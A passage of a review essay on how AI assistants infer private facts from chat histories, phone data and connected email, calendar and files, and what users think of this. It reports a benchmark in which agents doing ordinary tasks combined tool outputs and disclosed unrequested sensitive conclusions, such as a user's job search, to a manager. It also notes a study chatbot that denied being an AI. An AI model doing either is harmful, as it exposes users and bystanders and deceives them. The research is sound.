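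Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot made estimates about them or that the estimates were so accurate, and nine found them interesting. Seven had privacy concerns, and five described the experience as uncomfortable. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.11 on average, but this does not mean they approved of the chatbot making them. One woman said that if the estimate was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

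Using the controls, participants found differences in treatment that they disliked. When one participant changed his status to "low", his ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman who found the same was sad that the setting that gave better answers did not match who she was. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues saw no such consequences, and some might have been less comfortable if they had.

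### Studies from 2026

Feelings of exposure were more prominent in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026). Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot for an average of 24 days and then saw a map of their conversations. The map linked about 110 topics per person to areas of life such as work and relationships, and showed whether the person had discussed each one positively or negatively. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to profile people's values.

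Many participants were impressed, but one said the map went "much deeper than I thought" and made her feel exposed. Another said that Day, the chatbot, had seemed like a person but "in the background ... Day was taking notes". The bot's design may have strengthened this reaction, since the researchers had instructed it to talk like a good friend, and it denied being an AI in one of the chats they published. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet would have less reason to feel betrayed.

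Yun and colleagues also tested whether people recognised themselves in what a model wrote. Participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, on subjects such as wealth and community, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers that drew on the person's chats scored 77, answers with no personal information scored 51, and answers designed to be the opposite of the person scored 35. A generic answer can therefore seem fairly personal, so some of the accuracy people see in a profile may come from statements that would suit almost anyone. In another blind test, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart of their values based on their questionnaire answers to one the model had inferred.

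*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied ChatGPT itself, whereas two of the other studies used custom chatbots and the Reflective Layer was a research tool. Its 14 participants used ChatGPT to build a personal website, then looked at the memories it had saved about them. They generally found these accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single conversation that did not matter to them. One participant was alarmed to find a date of birth and planned to delete it. Some said they would share less or use temporary chats, while another was happy for the company to keep collecting information as long as the answers improved. Several liked ChatGPT remembering a project but did not want it to bring personal details into unrelated chats. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues drew a similar line between work and private life.

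Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had made a memory summary the default in ChatGPT and no longer showed individual entries unless users changed the setting. A summary might be easier to read, but it could hide a detail that a person would have wanted to delete.

### What the calm reactions might mean

The simplest explanation is that people accept most of these inferences. They chose to use ChatGPT, it helps them, and a better picture of them might make it more helpful. The strong link between comfort and usefulness supports this. So do their objections to advertisers, which suggest they were willing to give low ratings when they disapproved.

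The choice of participants could also explain much of the result. Fifteen of the 18 people in Monteiro and colleagues' study used language models every day, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. The method requires a long chat history, which excludes people who avoid chatbots because of privacy concerns. Participants must also upload that history, which probably deters some of the most worried users. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the share of people who would find at least one inference uncomfortable could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%.

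In 2018, Hitlin and colleagues asked Facebook users about a list that existed for advertising, and 51% disliked theirs. The closest equivalent in the ChatGPT study is the rating for use by advertisers, which was also below the midpoint, at 2.58. People in both studies may have felt much the same about advertisers having a profile of them, even though those in the ChatGPT study were otherwise calm.

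The research setting was also unusually safe. Participants could look at their inferences without sharing their screen, skip anything sensitive and stop at any time. The researchers collected no chats and only the inferences that participants chose to share. An inference about someone's health is easier to accept when no insurer or employer will see it. The comfort question referred to "the system", which some participants may have taken to mean the research tool and others ChatGPT. The woman who realised how much she had told OpenAI was clearly thinking of the company, but there is no way to know how many others were.

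Novelty may have mattered too. Many people enjoy reading about themselves, and a colourful map of one's own life is more entertaining than a settings page. On the emotion questionnaire, participants scored highest for feeling interested, attentive and alert, which people can also feel while reading bad news. The median score for positive emotions overall was only 3.2, which suggests that the other two items, "inspired" and "enthusiastic", scored a good deal lower. Participants answered the questionnaire only once, after seeing the inferences, so there is no way to tell from it whether their feelings had changed.

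Some of the comfort may also have been resignation. The participant who had "signed away" the violation called this a choice, but someone who believes a company already has the information might give the same rating because objecting seems pointless. People who react calmly may still change their behaviour. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, people who saw inferences from their phone data became less comfortable granting permissions to apps.

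### How a study could tell these explanations apart

A larger sample of the same kind would not settle the matter, because it would still consist of volunteers who like AI. Each explanation leads to a different prediction, and a study could test them together.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| People accept the inferences | They stay comfortable over time and leave the inferences in place when they can easily delete them |
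| The sample was unusually relaxed | People who refuse to upload their chats, or who seldom use AI, are more worried at the outset |
| The setting felt safe | Comfort falls when the profile is one that a company really holds and uses |
| The display was a novelty | Interest fades after several viewings, and comfort may fall with it |
| People are resigned | They report being comfortable but delete or restrict inferences once they have a control that works |

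Researchers would have to start with a random sample of chatbot users and ask them about privacy before mentioning that the study involves uploading their chat history. They could then compare those who agreed to upload with those who refused. Offering to run the analysis on the participant's own computer might persuade some of the more cautious people to take part.

Participants would then see one of several displays, chosen at random. One group would see inferences from their own chats, another only the observations, and a third a generic profile presented as their own. If people were equally comfortable with observations and inferences, their comfort would not depend on the inferences themselves. If they found the generic profile as interesting as a real one, the novelty of reading about oneself would explain much of the appeal. The researchers would have misled the third group, so they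 would need to explain this to them afterwards. Random assignment is practical in this kind of research. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants designed a chatbot, and only a randomly chosen group saw a prediction of its personality traits before talking to it.

The safety of the setting is harder to vary, because it would be cruel to tell people falsely that an insurer had their profile. Researchers could instead ask some participants to open the memory summary in their own ChatGPT account, which OpenAI holds and uses, and show others the same text in a research tool that deletes it afterwards. Both groups would get working buttons to correct, restrict or delete each item. The researchers would record how people used them, and repeat the ratings a month or two later, once the display was no longer new.

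## How people react to conclusions drawn from their phone data

A phone holds things that few people would type into a chatbot, such as photos of bank cards, years of appointments and a list of almost everyone they know. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Sarah Radway and her colleagues showed people what a language model concluded from this material. Their study had 465 participants, compared with 18 in the ChatGPT study by Monteiro and colleagues. The researchers asked participants how willing they were to share data before and after they saw the conclusions.

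### What participants did

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, half with Android phones and half with iPhones. Participants looked at a typical Android permission request. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how comfortable they would be giving a social media app such as Facebook or TikTok access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Next they installed the researchers' own app and gave it access to the same four kinds of data, plus reminders on iPhones.

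The app uploaded up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. The researchers had programmed it to prioritise screenshots, favourites and photos in folders with names such as "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's freely downloadable models searched the data for sensitive matters such as health, politics and relationships. A further step picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The conclusions participants saw were therefore more personal, and probably more accurate, than a random selection would have been.

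Participants rated the accuracy of each inference and how comfortable they were with it. They then read and rated the model's stated reasons. Finally, they deleted the app and answered the questions about a social media app a second time. The session took 33 minutes on average, and participants received $15.

### What the app got right and wrong

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Location was the most common subject (24.7% of inferences), followed by activities (17.6%) and finances (17.4%). Medical conditions came up in 8.5%, religion in 4.5% and mental health in 2.6%.

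Many of these partly or wholly restated what was in the data. One calendar contained an event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model concluded that the owner took Concerta and had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Only the diagnosis went beyond what the calendar stated. In another case, the model reported an overdue electricity bill after reading the balance in an image. Radway and colleagues count all of these as inferences, so the 48.8% does not separately measure how well the model did when it had to go beyond the data.

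Vague wording also made the app's inferences more likely to be right. Almost a quarter were about "you or someone close to you", and it will often be true that someone in a person's circle has a mental health problem. The researchers compare their result with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket only 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, while the app could choose its five best guesses about each person. The researchers call their accuracy figures a lower bound, since a large company would have more data and better models. That seems right if the company also picked its best guesses, but not for everything it might infer.

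A third of the errors participants explained were about income. The model often assumed that people earn what their neighbours earn, and 28.7% of participants had incomes below $25,000, compared with 8.2% of the US population. It made similar assumptions about ethnicity and religion, inferring that one person was probably Hispanic because they were in an area with many Hispanic residents. It also mistook people's current location for their home, as with one participant who was sitting in a doctor's office.

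The stated reasons should help people spot such mistakes, but they are not always reliable. For the electricity bill, the model cited searches in the user's browser history, which the app had never requested. A model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

### Conclusions about other people

Between 30% and 37% of the inferences were, or could have been, about someone other than the phone's owner. The range is wide because the researchers gave some inferences more than one label. About 10% to 13% were definitely about someone else, usually a relative or partner, and 2.2% were about a child.

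Some of the conclusions were highly personal. A calendar entry for an ultrasound, with a name attached, revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. The model concluded that the participant or someone close to them had a child with special needs because the contacts included a speech therapist and a physical therapist. It also inferred a child's genetic condition from the name of a paediatric clinic. The sister-in-law and the children had not installed the app, and the participant could not consent for them in any ordinary sense.

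A few participants objected for this reason. The model had connected one participant with the field of addiction recovery, and that person did not want it to be obvious which people in their life were in recovery. The researchers also asked participants whether each inference included other people's data, but they do not report the answers, so it is unclear how often participants noticed when it did.

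Research on AI privacy has tended to overlook the risk to people other than the user. *IDP-Bench* (2026) introduces a test for this risk and reports that existing tests of whether assistants handle personal data properly generally involve only one person's data. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li treat using a language model to work out sensitive facts about bystanders as a separate kind of threat from a model leaking data it already holds. A user's contacts and calendar make such inferences easy because they consist largely of information about other people.

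### How willingness to share changed

Comfort with sharing fell for all four kinds of data. Radway and colleagues estimated the change with a statistical model that works in odds:

odds of a higher comfort rating afterwards = odds before × e^β

For photos, β was −1.132, so the odds fell to e^(−1.132), or about 0.32 times their previous value. The last two columns of the table convert the published estimates into percentages for a participant with average views of the inferences and an average starting level of comfort. These percentages are the model's predictions, not a count of answers.

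| Data | Fall in the odds of a higher comfort rating | Chance of being comfortable before | Chance of being comfortable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 68% | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 56% | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 52% | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 40% | 19% | 12% |

People were at first more willing to share their photos than any other data, but by the end they were about as willing to share them as their calendar and location. Perhaps people think of photos as pictures of holidays and friends, and forget the screenshots of messages and bills. The app prioritized screenshots, which would have made it especially clear to people that their photos included them.

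Comfort fell most among people who disliked the inferences made about them. For photos, the odds of comfort fell by about 83% for someone whose comfort with the inferences was one standard deviation below average, and by about 39% for someone one standard deviation above.

The researchers also write that comfort fell most when people thought the inferences were accurate, but their figures do not support this well. For photos, calendar and location, the estimated effect of perceived accuracy on the change in comfort is small, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Only the interval for contacts excludes zero, and that estimate is hard to trust. Its margin of error is around 50 times smaller than the others, although the same 465 people answered the same kind of question, so there is probably an error in the calculation.

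At the end, the researchers asked an optional question about whether the experience would change how people grant permissions. Fifty-two percent said it would and 28% said it would not. About a quarter of those who answered no said they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would now be more comfortable sharing.

When people gave their reasons, 21.5% said they better understood what their data contains, and 14% said they better understood what others could infer from it. Part of the fall in comfort may therefore have come from reminding people what was on their phones. An app that displayed ten revealing screenshots and drew no inferences might have had some of the same effect.

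### How much of the change came from the inferences

The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing inferences from the effect of the rest of the session. Participants had read repeated assurances about privacy, watched a video warning about sensitive inferences, and handed their data to an unfamiliar app. They then answered the same questions again, when it must have been fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers acknowledge that people may have exaggerated their concern.

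In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), Farke and colleagues had people assign advertising interests to their own online activities, as an advertising system would. Their concern about Google's data collection did not change significantly. In previous work, people became less concerned after looking at Google's dashboard of their activity. So asking people about privacy before and after they look at their own data does not automatically make them more worried. This makes it less likely that the fall in the phone study was purely a product of the method, although the questions and tasks were quite different.

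Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?* They randomly assigned 200 people to use one of three versions of a browser extension for a week. The most detailed version showed information such as the user's apparent bedtime and possibly sensitive interests, while the simplest showed a few totals and lists of recent sites, trackers and interests. Among people with the detailed version, the share who were uncomfortable with trackers inferring their interests rose from 50% to more than 65%. Afterwards, fewer than a quarter of them were comfortable with it, compared with almost half of those with the simplest version. Taking part in a privacy study cannot explain that difference, because all three groups did so. The researchers describe the effect as small, which suggests that an equivalent control group in the phone study would have shown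 some of the same change but probably not all of it.

The phone study also measured people's stated intentions minutes after a vivid experience. Nobody checked whether participants later refused permissions or revoked any they had already granted. Many may never have followed through, as with chatbot users who plan to adjust their privacy settings.

About half of the eligible people declined to take part, which is unsurprising given the data the app required. The researchers point out that their participants scored about the same on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier studies. That is only partly reassuring, because someone can agree with every statement on the questionnaire, such as that companies should disclose how they use data, and still install the app. The refusals could have biased the results in either direction. People who declined may have been less comfortable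 to begin with, so their comfort might have fallen less, or they might have reacted more strongly to the conclusions drawn from their data.

The question about sharing was also about a social media company. An assistant offers something more direct in return, such as finding a free afternoon or an old receipt, so people may accept more from it. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues similarly accepted more from the platform than from advertisers. The phone results are reasonable evidence that examples of inference can make people more cautious, but they don't show how many would refuse an assistant.

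### Why accurate conclusions often bother people less

People in the phone study were more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones. They were comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences, but only 27% of extremely inaccurate ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and comfort was 0.263, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. This correlation is weak, and some of it could come from people who tend to rate everything high or low, since each person rated five inferences. It was still positive for every topic with at least ten inferences.

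Two earlier studies support the same conclusion, although they measured slightly different things. The Facebook figures are percentages of people, who each judged a whole profile, while the other two rows give percentages of individual inferences.

| Study | When the conclusions were accurate | When they were inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's 2018 survey of Facebook users | 48% uncomfortable | 78% uncomfortable |
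| Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT histories | 9% uncomfortable | 65% uncomfortable |
| Radway and colleagues, phone data | 66% comfortable | 27% comfortable (extremely inaccurate only) |

Reitinger and colleagues are the main exception. They concluded that accurate displays of people's tracking data were creepier, and 61% of their participants agreed that accuracy was related to creepiness. But accuracy was significantly correlated with creepiness for only five of the ten new displays and none of the eight simpler ones. In a regression that also accounted for whether a display raised privacy concerns, accurate displays had about 20% lower odds of a higher creepiness rating. These results could both be true if accuracy makes displays creepier mainly by raising privacy concerns, since adjusting for those concerns would then remove most of that effect.

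The studies reviewed in the browsing-data paper had mostly found that people were more comfortable with accurate advertising profiles. The paper suggests that its own result differed because it used live browsing data, whereas an older profile may describe interests a person no longer has. The phone study makes this explanation less convincing, since it used the current contents of people's phones and still found more comfort with accurate inferences.

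The wording of the question probably matters more. Reitinger and colleagues asked whether a display was creepy, while the phone study asked whether people were comfortable with an inference. In an earlier study that Reitinger and colleagues describe, most participants both called tracking creepy and were comfortable with companies inferring their interests.

The displays also differed in kind. An accurate chart of someone's bedtimes shows that a company could be watching them. A statement such as "You have a moderate to high income" is closer to an acquaintance's description, and people dislike being misdescribed. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities might reach the same conclusion. But another was happy for people to think they were rich, so a wrong inference can please someone if it is flattering.

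People may not respond mainly to an inference's accuracy. When participants in the phone study disliked an accurate inference, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the information was sensitive or private. When they were comfortable with one, 40.7% of their explanations mentioned that the information was not sensitive or private. Some added that it was obvious or already on LinkedIn. In the ChatGPT study, accuracy and usefulness tended to go together. After Monteiro and colleagues accounted for usefulness, intrusiveness and surprise, accuracy no longer had a clear effect on whether people would let the platform, advertisers or other tools use an inference. An assistant that made fewer mistakes would probably annoy people less, but greater accuracy would not make it acceptable for the assistant to know about their health.

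Overall, the phone participants were somewhat less comfortable with the inferences than the ChatGPT users, with average ratings of about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.97. They also rated fewer inferences as at least somewhat accurate (about 66%, compared with 77%), which may explain part of the gap. The phone sample was also much broader, and its members had not chosen to share this information with a chatbot.

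The 66% figure also doesn't mean that people were happy to share the data used to make an accurate inference. Someone may be comfortable with a research app inferring their job and then deleting the result, but still not want a social media company to have their photos.

### What combining sources adds

An assistant that can read several kinds of data might reach conclusions that no single kind supports. Alice's sick-leave email suggests a fever, but if her calendar also listed a scan and her contacts included a cancer specialist, a fever would no longer be the most likely explanation. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example from public data, in which a workplace listed on LinkedIn and gym visits posted on a sports app together reveal someone's daily route.

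The phone study does not measure whether people react differently to inferences drawn from several kinds of data together. The researchers' system analysed each kind separately, then chose the best five inferences from the combined list. A few of the stated reasons mention two sources, such as contacts and location, but no participant saw both a set of inferences from separate sources and a set from all sources together.

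Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, isolated the effect of combination in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a calendar or a search history. They wrote 1,000 artificial cases that each had to meet three conditions:

- The conclusion is sensitive, and the task does not require it.
- No single tool's output is enough to support the conclusion.
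- Some combination of two or more outputs is enough.

In one illustration, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, a contact card identifies the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history shows a search on whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job, and the report goes to the user's manager.

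Across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. No attacker was involved, and the user had not asked for the conclusion. When four of the models reasoned at length before answering, they still disclosed it in 81.4% of cases on average. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced disclosure only slightly.

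These rates are high partly because the researchers built every case to contain something to find. They started from a sensitive conclusion and divided the clues among tools that the task required. Qiao and colleagues say that their test does not estimate how often this happens in real use. It also can't show how much combining sources improves accuracy about real people, since the researchers decided in advance what the clues meant. The test does show that current agents combine such clues without being asked and usually reveal the result.

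*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), another test with artificial data, compared how well models infer 12 personal attributes from text alone and from text with images. Images helped a great deal with visible attributes, and several models identified sex correctly more than 95% of the time. Income remained the hardest attribute to infer. For a few attributes, adding images made little difference or even lowered accuracy, which fits the phone study, where a person's location often misled the model about their income.

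The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reports that existing safeguards protect least against conclusions that an agent draws by combining information from several sources or sessions. It also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all the data it can reach under a single privacy policy. There is even less evidence from real users. No study seems to have had a model draw conclusions from the same people's photos, calendar, contacts and messages, first separately and then together, and asked those people which conclusions were right and which they had expected.

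## What people agree to when they connect email, calendars and files

People must connect their email, calendar and files before an assistant can combine them. The screens they see when they do this list the accounts and data involved but give little idea of what the assistant could conclude from them. Few people read privacy policies, so these screens may be the only explanation of an assistant's access that many users see.

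### Connecting an account to ChatGPT

To connect Gmail, a ChatGPT user opens the settings menu, selects "Plugins", chooses the app and presses "Connect", according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. They then sign in to Google, where an authorisation screen lists the services and permissions that ChatGPT is requesting. The user has to approve all of them, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, and anyone who leaves one out gets an error message and has to try again. People who want to share less can connect fewer Google apps.

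A mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* listed the Gmail permission as "gmail.modify", which covers changing messages as well as reading them. Someone who only wants ChatGPT to find an old receipt would therefore have to give it access to the whole mailbox.

Some connections give access to more than their names suggest. The plugin for Apple's iCloud Calendar, for example, can also look up the user's contacts. ChatGPT may also pass details from chats and memory to a connected app. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design app Canva for a business flyer, and ChatGPT may share that they have a dog-walking business, which is recorded in its memory.

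After a user connects an app, a separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks before using it. The choices range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, deleting a file, buying something or sharing sensitive health information. The list does not include reading several apps and drawing a conclusion from them. Under the default setting, a user could probably get an answer based on their email and calendar without seeing another permission request. A stricter setting makes ChatGPT ask more often but does not reduce what it can access.

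If memory is on, ChatGPT may also remember information from a connected app. OpenAI may train its models on this information if the user has left model training on, but its rule for Google apps is stricter. It does not train its general models on data taken directly from those apps, or on anything derived from it, unless the user submits the conversation as feedback, pastes the data in, or receives it in a reply. The last exception could apparently cover a conclusion about Alice's health that ChatGPT stated in a reply. The same page warns that Google data may be sensitive and advises people to connect it only if they are comfortable with ChatGPT using it, but this doesn't help them work out what ChatGPT might infer.

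### Connecting Google's apps to Gemini

Google calls its version Personal Intelligence. Eligible users see a card inviting them to turn it on, then choose "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect". Google described four switches in a help page from the feature's early US release:

- Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive
- Google Photos
- Search services, which include Search, Maps and Shopping
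- YouTube

The connections are off by default, and they stayed that way when Google expanded the feature, according to Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World*. But Workspace has a single switch, so a user who wants help with their calendar must also connect their email and files.

Google is more open than OpenAI about combining sources. On its help page, Google promises insights about "you, your relationships, and people in your world" and explains that Gemini can relate information from different apps. The examples are all benefits, such as a tailored itinerary, and none includes anything a person might have preferred to keep private.

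Connecting an app can also require other settings. For Google Photos, users had to turn on face grouping, pick out their own face, and let Google infer where photos without location data were taken. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, Workspace is available only while a setting called "Keep activity" is on. While it is on, Google also uses the person's chats to improve its AI models, and human reviewers read some of them. Someone who wants Gemini to search their inbox therefore has to accept this.

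Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) has the most direct statement about inference. It says that Gemini does not train directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but does train on prompts and replies, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer those prompts. It also says that Gemini tries not to make assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user raises them. This may spare people an unwelcome remark, but Gemini can still read the emails that would support such assumptions.

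Apps can also connect without the card. A user can type @ and the name of an app to direct a question to it. If the app is not yet connected, Gemini will either ask for permission or simply connect it, according to Google's page on connected apps. Some other apps work with Gemini automatically until the user disconnects them.

### Withdrawing access

Both companies let people disconnect an app in the settings. This stops the assistant from reading the app's data in future but does not delete what it has already taken. In ChatGPT, old chats, saved files and memories remain. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* points out that deleting a memory doesn't disconnect the app. ChatGPT could therefore find the same information again.

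If users want Gemini to forget something, Google tells them to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If the information came from an email and they delete only that email, Gemini may keep using it for days. Turning "Keep activity" off cuts Gemini's access to Workspace, but turning it on again restores the earlier connections. A person who turns it back on months later, for an unrelated reason, could give Gemini access to their inbox again without meaning to.

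People can withdraw access only if they remember giving it. There is little evidence on whether they do, since neither the phone study by Radway and colleagues nor the permission study described below tested whether people remember which apps can read their accounts. Some earlier phone research examined a different question, whether people know that permissions can be revoked.

Companies can help by asking for permission again when they change how they use the data. Google partly did this with Personal Intelligence. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, people who had already connected apps kept only basic features, such as looking things up. If they started to turn on the new version, Google switched off the old connections and let them choose again. OpenAI's connections can also become more revealing. Since 28 August 2026, Notebookcheck reported, paying users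 have been able to use several Google accounts in one conversation, so ChatGPT can read someone's work and personal calendars together. The user has to connect the second account, but nothing in OpenAI's instructions suggests that the connection request describes what the two calendars might reveal together.

### How phones ask for permission

Phone apps request access to one kind of data at a time, often when they first need it. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* compares how this works on Android and iPhone. An Android request names the data, such as photos or contacts, but does not have to include a reason. On an iPhone, the request must include the developer's reason, and Apple rejects apps that leave it out.

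The iPhone's approach is better, but Apple sets few requirements for the reason developers give when requesting access, so they tend to describe the benefits. "To find times when you are free" would explain why an assistant needs a calendar, but not that the calendar could reveal an illness. Neither Apple nor Google requires developers to state what an app could infer. Both make developers describe in the app stores how they collect and share data, but can't check what happens to it on a developer's servers.

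### Five requests and 26 combinations

Suppose a multi-source assistant, meaning one that can read several kinds of a person's data, asks separately for email, calendar, files, photos and location. The user answers five requests. The number of ways to combine two or more of these sources is:

2⁵ − 5 − 1 = 26

2⁵ is the number of possible selections of sources, and the subtraction removes the five single sources and the empty selection. That leaves ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four, and all five together. Someone who has connected four sources and adds a fifth answers one more request but makes 15 new combinations possible.

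None of the five requests covers a particular combination of data. Google's is a partial exception, because Google tells people that Gemini works across their apps, and people who choose "Connect all" accept every combination at once. But people who read that an assistant combines data still don't learn what their own email and location would reveal together.

The count shows how much the requests leave out, but it doesn't measure risk, because most combinations will reveal nothing important about most people and a single email can reveal a great deal. Few people would want to answer 26 more requests, one for each combination.

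Harmless details from different sources can reveal something private when combined. In a made-up example, Alice's calendar says "afternoon off" every three weeks, on a Tuesday. A pharmacy receipt in her email lists ginger sweets, a soft toothbrush and a thermometer. On one of those Tuesdays, her phone's location data puts her on a city block with a library, several shops and a hospital's outpatient building. Each detail has many ordinary explanations, but together they suggest chemotherapy, which doctors often give in three-week cycles and which can cause nausea, a sore mouth and a dangerous risk of infection.

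Suppose that one person in 200 like Alice is having chemotherapy. Suppose also that the calendar pattern is 8 times as common among people having chemotherapy as among others, the receipt 5 times as common, and the location 10 times as common. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, an assistant can multiply them:

odds afterwards = odds before × 8 × 5 × 10

| What the assistant reads | Chance that Alice is having chemotherapy |
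|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.5% |
| Receipt | 2.5% |
| Calendar | 3.9% |
| Location | 4.8% |
| Calendar and receipt | 17% |
| Receipt and location | 20% |
| Calendar and location | 29% |
| All three | 67% |

Alice could consider each request carefully, correctly decide that that source reveals almost nothing about her health, and still end up with an assistant that could conclude she probably has cancer.

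The conclusion could also be wrong. If Alice were driving her father to his treatment and shopping for him, the evidence would look much the same. Venkatachary lists this kind of mistake among Gemini's known problems, giving the example of a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother and then gets suggestions for similar concerts.

### What people choose when an assistant asks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people answer more specific requests. They asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a future personal assistant. Participants saw tasks such as retrieving tax details, along with the apps and data the assistant would use. For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers:

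- Yes, always share
- Yes, but ask me next time
- No, but ask me next time
- No, never share

Each person answered 20 of these questions. Five included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that the assistant or an app might collect too much.

The answers depended heavily on the subject. The table shows five of the eight areas.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
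|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All eight areas | 33.8% | 10.7% |

People were surprisingly willing to give standing permission for health and fitness tasks. When a health task involved a calendar, they chose "always share" 54.8% of the time and "never share" only 4.8%. Always sharing may be reasonable for someone who wants help booking a hospital appointment, but a calendar can also reveal sensitive facts. In the phone study, an ultrasound appointment pointed to a pregnancy.

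People's choices also varied within an area, so a single setting for travel would have suited few of them. They chose "always share" for 43.9% of travel requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which in these tasks held documents such as passport scans.

People also made different choices about the same data. Nearly everyone made the same choice about sharing music listening history, but participants split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details. Older participants were less likely to choose "always share", while those more familiar with AI shared more.

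By the researchers' standard of what each task required, 97% of participants shared unneeded data at least once. In some questions, participants first picked out the data they thought the assistant would need. They then shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they had wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

Requests for unnecessary data made some people more cautious. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79% when the assistant asked for such data. The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand to put them in a careful frame of mind, so people may be less careful in daily life. Participants also got no real help in return for sharing.

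Wu and colleagues asked people about pieces of data, such as a passport number, but not about what an assistant could infer from them. Their results do not show whether people would have answered differently if they had known about those inferences.

### Letting software decide

An assistant that works by itself is much less useful if it often asks for permission, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them. Wu and colleagues therefore built a system to predict each person's answers. It gave OpenAI's o3-mini model the person's earlier choices, demographic details and attitudes to privacy and AI. It also used collaborative filtering, which bases predictions on what people with similar past choices decided.

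The system correctly predicted 85.1% of "always share" and "never share" decisions. The researchers excluded answers of "yes" or "no" with a request to be asked again, which made up more than half of the total. The test therefore shows how well software can predict people's decisions when they are willing to let it decide, but provides little evidence about the decisions they want to make themselves.

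The system's advantage over a crude guess is also smaller than it first appears. People allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the system did slightly worse, at 66.9%. With choices from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Wrongly sharing data is more serious than wrongly refusing to share it, because the person may have to step in after a refusal but can't take back data that has been shared. The system would have shared the data in about 15% of the cases where people had chosen "never share". Using only its most confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the decisions, so people would have to make the rest themselves. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy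 on 27.3% of decisions, though it cannot handle kinds of data it has not seen before.

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, also found it hard to predict individuals' choices without a record of their past choices. They combined data from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, and asked nine language models to answer as 1,000 real participants, given information such as their demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people's answers only 40.4% of the time, though most questions had four or five possible answers, which made the task harder than predicting yes or no. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best guide to their choices, so a short questionnaire about privacy would be a poor substitute for asking people about the data itself.

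ChatGPT's default setting already approves some actions automatically based on their risk, whereas the system built by Wu and colleagues tries to predict what a particular person would want. A rule based on risk treats people more alike, but it doesn't depend on whether their past choices were wise.

Wu and colleagues counted a predicted permission decision as correct when it matched what the person had chosen. They tested only requests for data that the task needed, so their results don't show how the system would handle unnecessary requests. But a system that learned from a person's oversharing would probably repeat it. Using similar users' choices would not help if those users had misunderstood the same things. And if people become less willing to share after they see what a model can infer, as they did in the phone study, a system trained on their earlier answers would keep granting access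 they no longer wanted to give.

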